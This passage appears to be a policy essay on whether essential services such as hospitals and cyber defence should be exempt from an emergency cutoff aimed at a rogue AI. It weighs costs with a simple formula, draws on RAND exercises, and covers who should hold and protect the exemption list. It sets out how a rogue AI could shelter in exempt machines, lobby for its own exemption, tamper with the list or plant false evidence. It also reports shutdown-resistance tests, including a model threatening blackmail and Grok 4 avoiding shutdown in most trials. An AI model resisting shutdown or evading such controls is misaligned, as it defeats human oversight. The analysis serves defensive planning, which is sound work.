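Fewer services would need exemptions if they never came to depend on AI. To that end, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes a safety requirement that AI must not create dependencies that prevent an emergency shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues argue more narrowly that in some areas, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, relying on a fallback may be riskier than limiting the AI's role from the start. Keeping AI out of essential services also means officials don't have to decide during an emergency whether a hospital's AI is safe enough to leave on.

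The case for using AI anyway is that it may save lives every day, while a cutoff may never come. Suppose, for illustration, that AI scan-reading saves 20 lives a year in one country, and that a three-day cutoff happens once in 50 years. Going without the AI for all 50 years would lead to 1,000 more deaths, while using it and losing it for those three days would lead to about 0.16 more deaths on average, if hospitals could go back to working as they did before.

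This is a good argument for using the AI but a poor one for exempting it. The argument also fails if hospitals have let their radiologists go, because three days without the AI could then be much worse than three days in a hospital that never had it. Hospitals can reasonably use AI for work their staff could take back, but officials should be much more reluctant to allow it where nobody could take over.

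AI for cyber defence is harder to do without, because defenders need it most during the emergency, when human analysts might be too slow against an AI attacker. A planned exemption makes more sense here, with a cap on hardware and a different model from the suspect one.

### A rule for deciding

Officials can compare the harm that an exemption would prevent with the harm it might cause. A simple version of the comparison uses four quantities:

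- *C* is the harm from cutting off the services.
- *p* is the chance that the alarm is real.
- *q* is the added chance that the AI survives because of the exemption.
- *L* is the loss if it survives.

Officials should exempt the services when

*C* > *p* × *q* × *L*.

*C* and *L* must be in the same unit, such as deaths. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose cutting off a group of hospitals would cost 1,000 lives, a surviving AI would cost a million, and the alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being real. The two sides are equal when

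*q* = 1,000 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000,000) = 0.002,

or 0.2 per cent. The exemption is worthwhile if it adds less than that to the AI's chance of survival. If the alarm has only a 5 per cent chance of being real, the break-even *q* rises to 2 per cent.

The case for an exemption is stronger when false alarms are likely, because a cutoff harms patients whether or not there is a rogue AI, while an exemption can help a rogue AI only if there is one. Officials may often have to act on doubtful alarms. According to the commentator Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, OpenAI told members of Congress in September 2026 that its staff have 30 minutes to verify an alert. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if someone triggers it too aggressively or without clear standards.

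A doubtful alarm doesn't always justify more exemptions, though. Leaders may order a cutoff on weak evidence because they fear an enormous loss. If *p* falls from 50 to 5 per cent while *L* rises from one million to ten million, the break-even *q* is 0.2 per cent again.

Fixed connections and caps can make an exemption safer by lowering *q*, and paper records and practised staff can make it less necessary by lowering *C*. If a fallback reduces the harm of a cutoff from 1,000 deaths to 100, the break-even *q* for the 50 per cent alarm falls to 0.02 per cent, and cutting off the service may then be the better choice.

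### Why *q* is the hardest to estimate

Past outages and rehearsals give some idea of *C*, and investigators can argue about *p* from the evidence they have. *L* is largely a guess, but officials who order a cutoff must already believe the danger is large enough to justify one. They may never have had a reason to estimate *q*.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* explains why loss of control in general is hard to quantify, and the same reasons apply to *q*. No catastrophic loss of control has happened, so there is no past rate to use. No established method breaks such an event into steps with measurable probabilities, and tests of what AI systems are inclined to do are still immature.

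More testing would be of limited help. To be 95 per cent confident that *q* was below 0.2 per cent, officials would need about 1,500 independent trials in which an AI never survived in the exempt systems. For 2 per cent, they would need about 150. Even then, the AI in the trials might be less capable or less prepared than the one that escaped.

Officials only need to judge whether *q* is above or below break-even. A substation's protective relays can't store or run a large model, so exempting them probably adds far less than 0.2 per cent. Exempting a cloud region with thousands of working accelerators could easily add far more. A hospital server room with a few accelerators and an ordinary internet connection is harder to judge, and it may be easier to turn off the accelerators and block the connection than to estimate the risk of leaving them on.

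*q* also depends on what else stays on. It may be close to zero if the AI already has copies on home computers or abroad. Because exempt sites might pool their hardware, officials should estimate *q* for the whole list as well as for each entry.

People who fear human extinction get a very different answer from the same rule. If *L* is eight billion deaths and *p* is 50 per cent, the break-even *q* for the hospitals is one in four million. Almost no exemption would pass, and nobody could estimate such a small probability reliably. Officials planning for that scenario would do better to lower *C* through measures such as stored food and paper records.

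### Would leaders order the cutoff?

Exemptions might make leaders more willing to act, as Gruetzemacher's argument about manageable harm suggests. Suppose a total cutoff always works, but leaders authorise it in only 40 per cent of the cases that need one. A cutoff with exemptions works 90 per cent of the time, and they authorise it in 80 per cent of cases. The total cutoff then succeeds in 40 per cent of cases, and the cutoff with exemptions succeeds in

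0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72,

or 72 per cent. These numbers are illustrative too. With those authorisation rates, exemptions improve the odds as long as the cutoff still works more than half the time. If it works 90 per cent of the time, leaders need to authorise it in at least 45 per cent of cases for exemptions to help.

A total cutoff wouldn't always work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that for any shutdown to work, people must identify the dangerous activity in time, confine it to machines they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Legal delays and backup power would hamper a cutoff with or without exemptions. If such problems halved both success rates, a cutoff would still succeed more often with exemptions (36 per cent) than without them (20 per cent).

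However, leaders might also be quicker to order the milder cutoff when there is no rogue AI. If they would order a total cutoff in 40 per cent of false alarms, but a cutoff with exemptions in 80 per cent, the exemptions would reduce the overall harm from false alarms only if they more than halved the harm of each cutoff. The list of exempt services must also be ready before an emergency, because a rogue AI would have two more days to spread if leaders spent two days arguing over which hospitals to spare.

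Gruetzemacher points out that automatic circuit breakers don't depend on leaders' willingness to act, because nobody has to authorise them. He also suggests that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI from trying to take control. Exemptions could make the threat more credible by making leaders more willing to carry it out, but they might also weaken it by giving the AI somewhere to shelter.

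### An AI that lobbies for exemptions

The 90 per cent success rate depends on officials choosing exemptions for good reasons. If a rogue AI persuades them to spare machines that it can use, the cutoff might work only 40 per cent of the time. Leaders who authorised it in 80 per cent of cases would then succeed in 32 per cent of all cases, fewer than with the total cutoff.

A rogue AI would attract less suspicion by asking for an exemption than by arguing against the cutoff, because many honest people would be asking for exemptions too. A hospital administrator might even use the hospital's AI assistant to write the application, and the assistant could then make a persuasive case for keeping itself on.

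Some models have resisted shutdown in tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes one in which Claude 4 threatened to reveal a fictional supervisor's affair unless its shutdown was cancelled. In another test, researchers told models to comply with shutdown requests. Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 72 per cent of the time, while o3 did so 2 per cent of the time and GPT-5 never did. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when researchers told it to put shutdown above every other instruction. The paper treats as a separate question whether models would resist when the result would be a catastrophe. Neither test involved lobbying for an exemption.

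*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts a model as resisting shutdown if it pleads against it, bargains, or asks a user to talk to management, but not if it offers to finish tasks, export data or write handover notes. Hospitals could apply the same distinction by letting staff use an assistant to prepare for its absence but not to argue for its exemption. Officials should base the exemption on a rehearsal in which the hospital tried to manage without the service.

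### What players chose in RAND's exercises

No one seems to have measured how often leaders would authorise either kind of cutoff, but RAND published some relevant evidence in October 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which 11 to 14 people at a time played senior officials advising the US president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

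At the start of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. After a week of game time, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading around the world.

Until then, the players' choices depended on whom they suspected. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war and would have prepared to confront China elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. For a terrorist attack, they might have wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's rapid help to lock down networks. They couldn't mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation, so they wanted a much faster way to identify an attacker.

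They also looked for measures they wouldn't regret, whoever was responsible. One was to isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised. But if one of those data centres held a hospital's records, isolating it could harm patients whoever the attacker was. Isolation is a low-regret measure only if officials have already arranged exemptions or fallbacks for the services those data centres host.

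The players wanted to shut down only the riskiest systems but didn't know which those were, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's critical infrastructure sectors, which are broad enough to include hotels and stadiums. They wanted to take vulnerable infrastructure offline before an attacker could compromise it, but an exemption list would keep it running. One official could therefore exempt a hospital that another planned to disconnect. A better list would specify how each service should run, for example with its records system on and its internet connection off.

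The exercises give mixed support to the idea that exemptions make leaders more willing to act. The players asked for better estimates of the social and economic effects of emergency measures, so they cared about collateral damage. But uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. Smith and colleagues didn't compare a cutoff with exemptions to one without. People may also choose more cautiously when real patients are at risk than in an exercise.

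In every run, players wanted backups for finance, food and health care, in case the AI had compromised the main systems beyond easy recovery. Some players in each run also argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI. Better backups would reduce the need for exemptions, though AI defences might still require one.

### Who should hold the list

Somebody has to be responsible for taking services off the exemption list as well as adding them, because otherwise the list would probably keep growing. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* identifies a similar gap in AI companies' published safety plans, which name someone who can expand an AI's deployment but nobody with matching authority to cut it back. The plans also describe lists of commands that an AI may run without approval, but not who writes those lists. The companies may have people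 in these roles without saying so publicly.

American lawmakers disagree about who should control the shutdown switch. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown, while Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch mainly with developers, according to Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026). The Hungarian newspaper warns that government control would give officials great power over private companies, and that company control would leave the last safeguard to firms competing to build stronger models.

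Developers would be a particularly poor choice to hold an exemption list, because an exemption for their own product would help them sell it. A security agency has no such interest but may not know what a stroke unit needs. Health and energy regulators could propose exemptions, and a security agency could refuse them and cap the total. Cloud providers would carry them out. Two people from different organisations should approve every change, so that an AI would have to deceive both.

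There seems to be no research on how secret the list of exempt services should be. Officials could publish the criteria, the types of service and the total capacity they plan to spare, so the public can judge whether the list is reasonable. They should keep machine addresses and network details secret. Each cloud provider needs only the entries for its own customers, so an AI that broke into one provider wouldn't get the whole list.

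Keeping the exemption list secret makes omissions like the Texas gas wells harder for outsiders to spot. Each hospital should at least be able to check its own entry and which of its suppliers the list covers. Secrecy also gives limited protection, because an AI can guess that large hospitals will be exempt. Officials should grant only exemptions they would accept even if the AI had read the list.

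Protecting the list from tampering is more important than keeping it secret. An AI that reads the list still has to get into an exempt machine, but an AI that adds a line can exempt a machine it already controls. Officials could keep signed copies offline, including on paper, and compare them before a cutoff. They shouldn't rely on an emailed list or a phone call, because players in one of RAND's exercises pointed out that a rogue AI like the one in their scenario would probably have compromised much of the world's telecoms.

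### How exemptions should end

An exemption should have an end date, and officials should end it sooner if the hospital no longer needs the service or investigators find signs of the rogue AI. The AI could plant false evidence to get a hospital cut off, so when the evidence is weak, officials could start by blocking the hospital's outside connections. Staff could then switch to paper or a clean server before anyone turned off the suspect machines.

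Exempt machines need particular care when the wider cutoff ends. Gruetzemacher would keep each emergency measure against a hostile AI in place until someone had verified that the threat was gone. Engineers can check other machines as they restart, but the exempt ones may have been running throughout, so engineers should reload them from clean copies before reconnecting them. Otherwise, an AI hidden in a hospital's server could spread back to the machines engineers had just cleaned.
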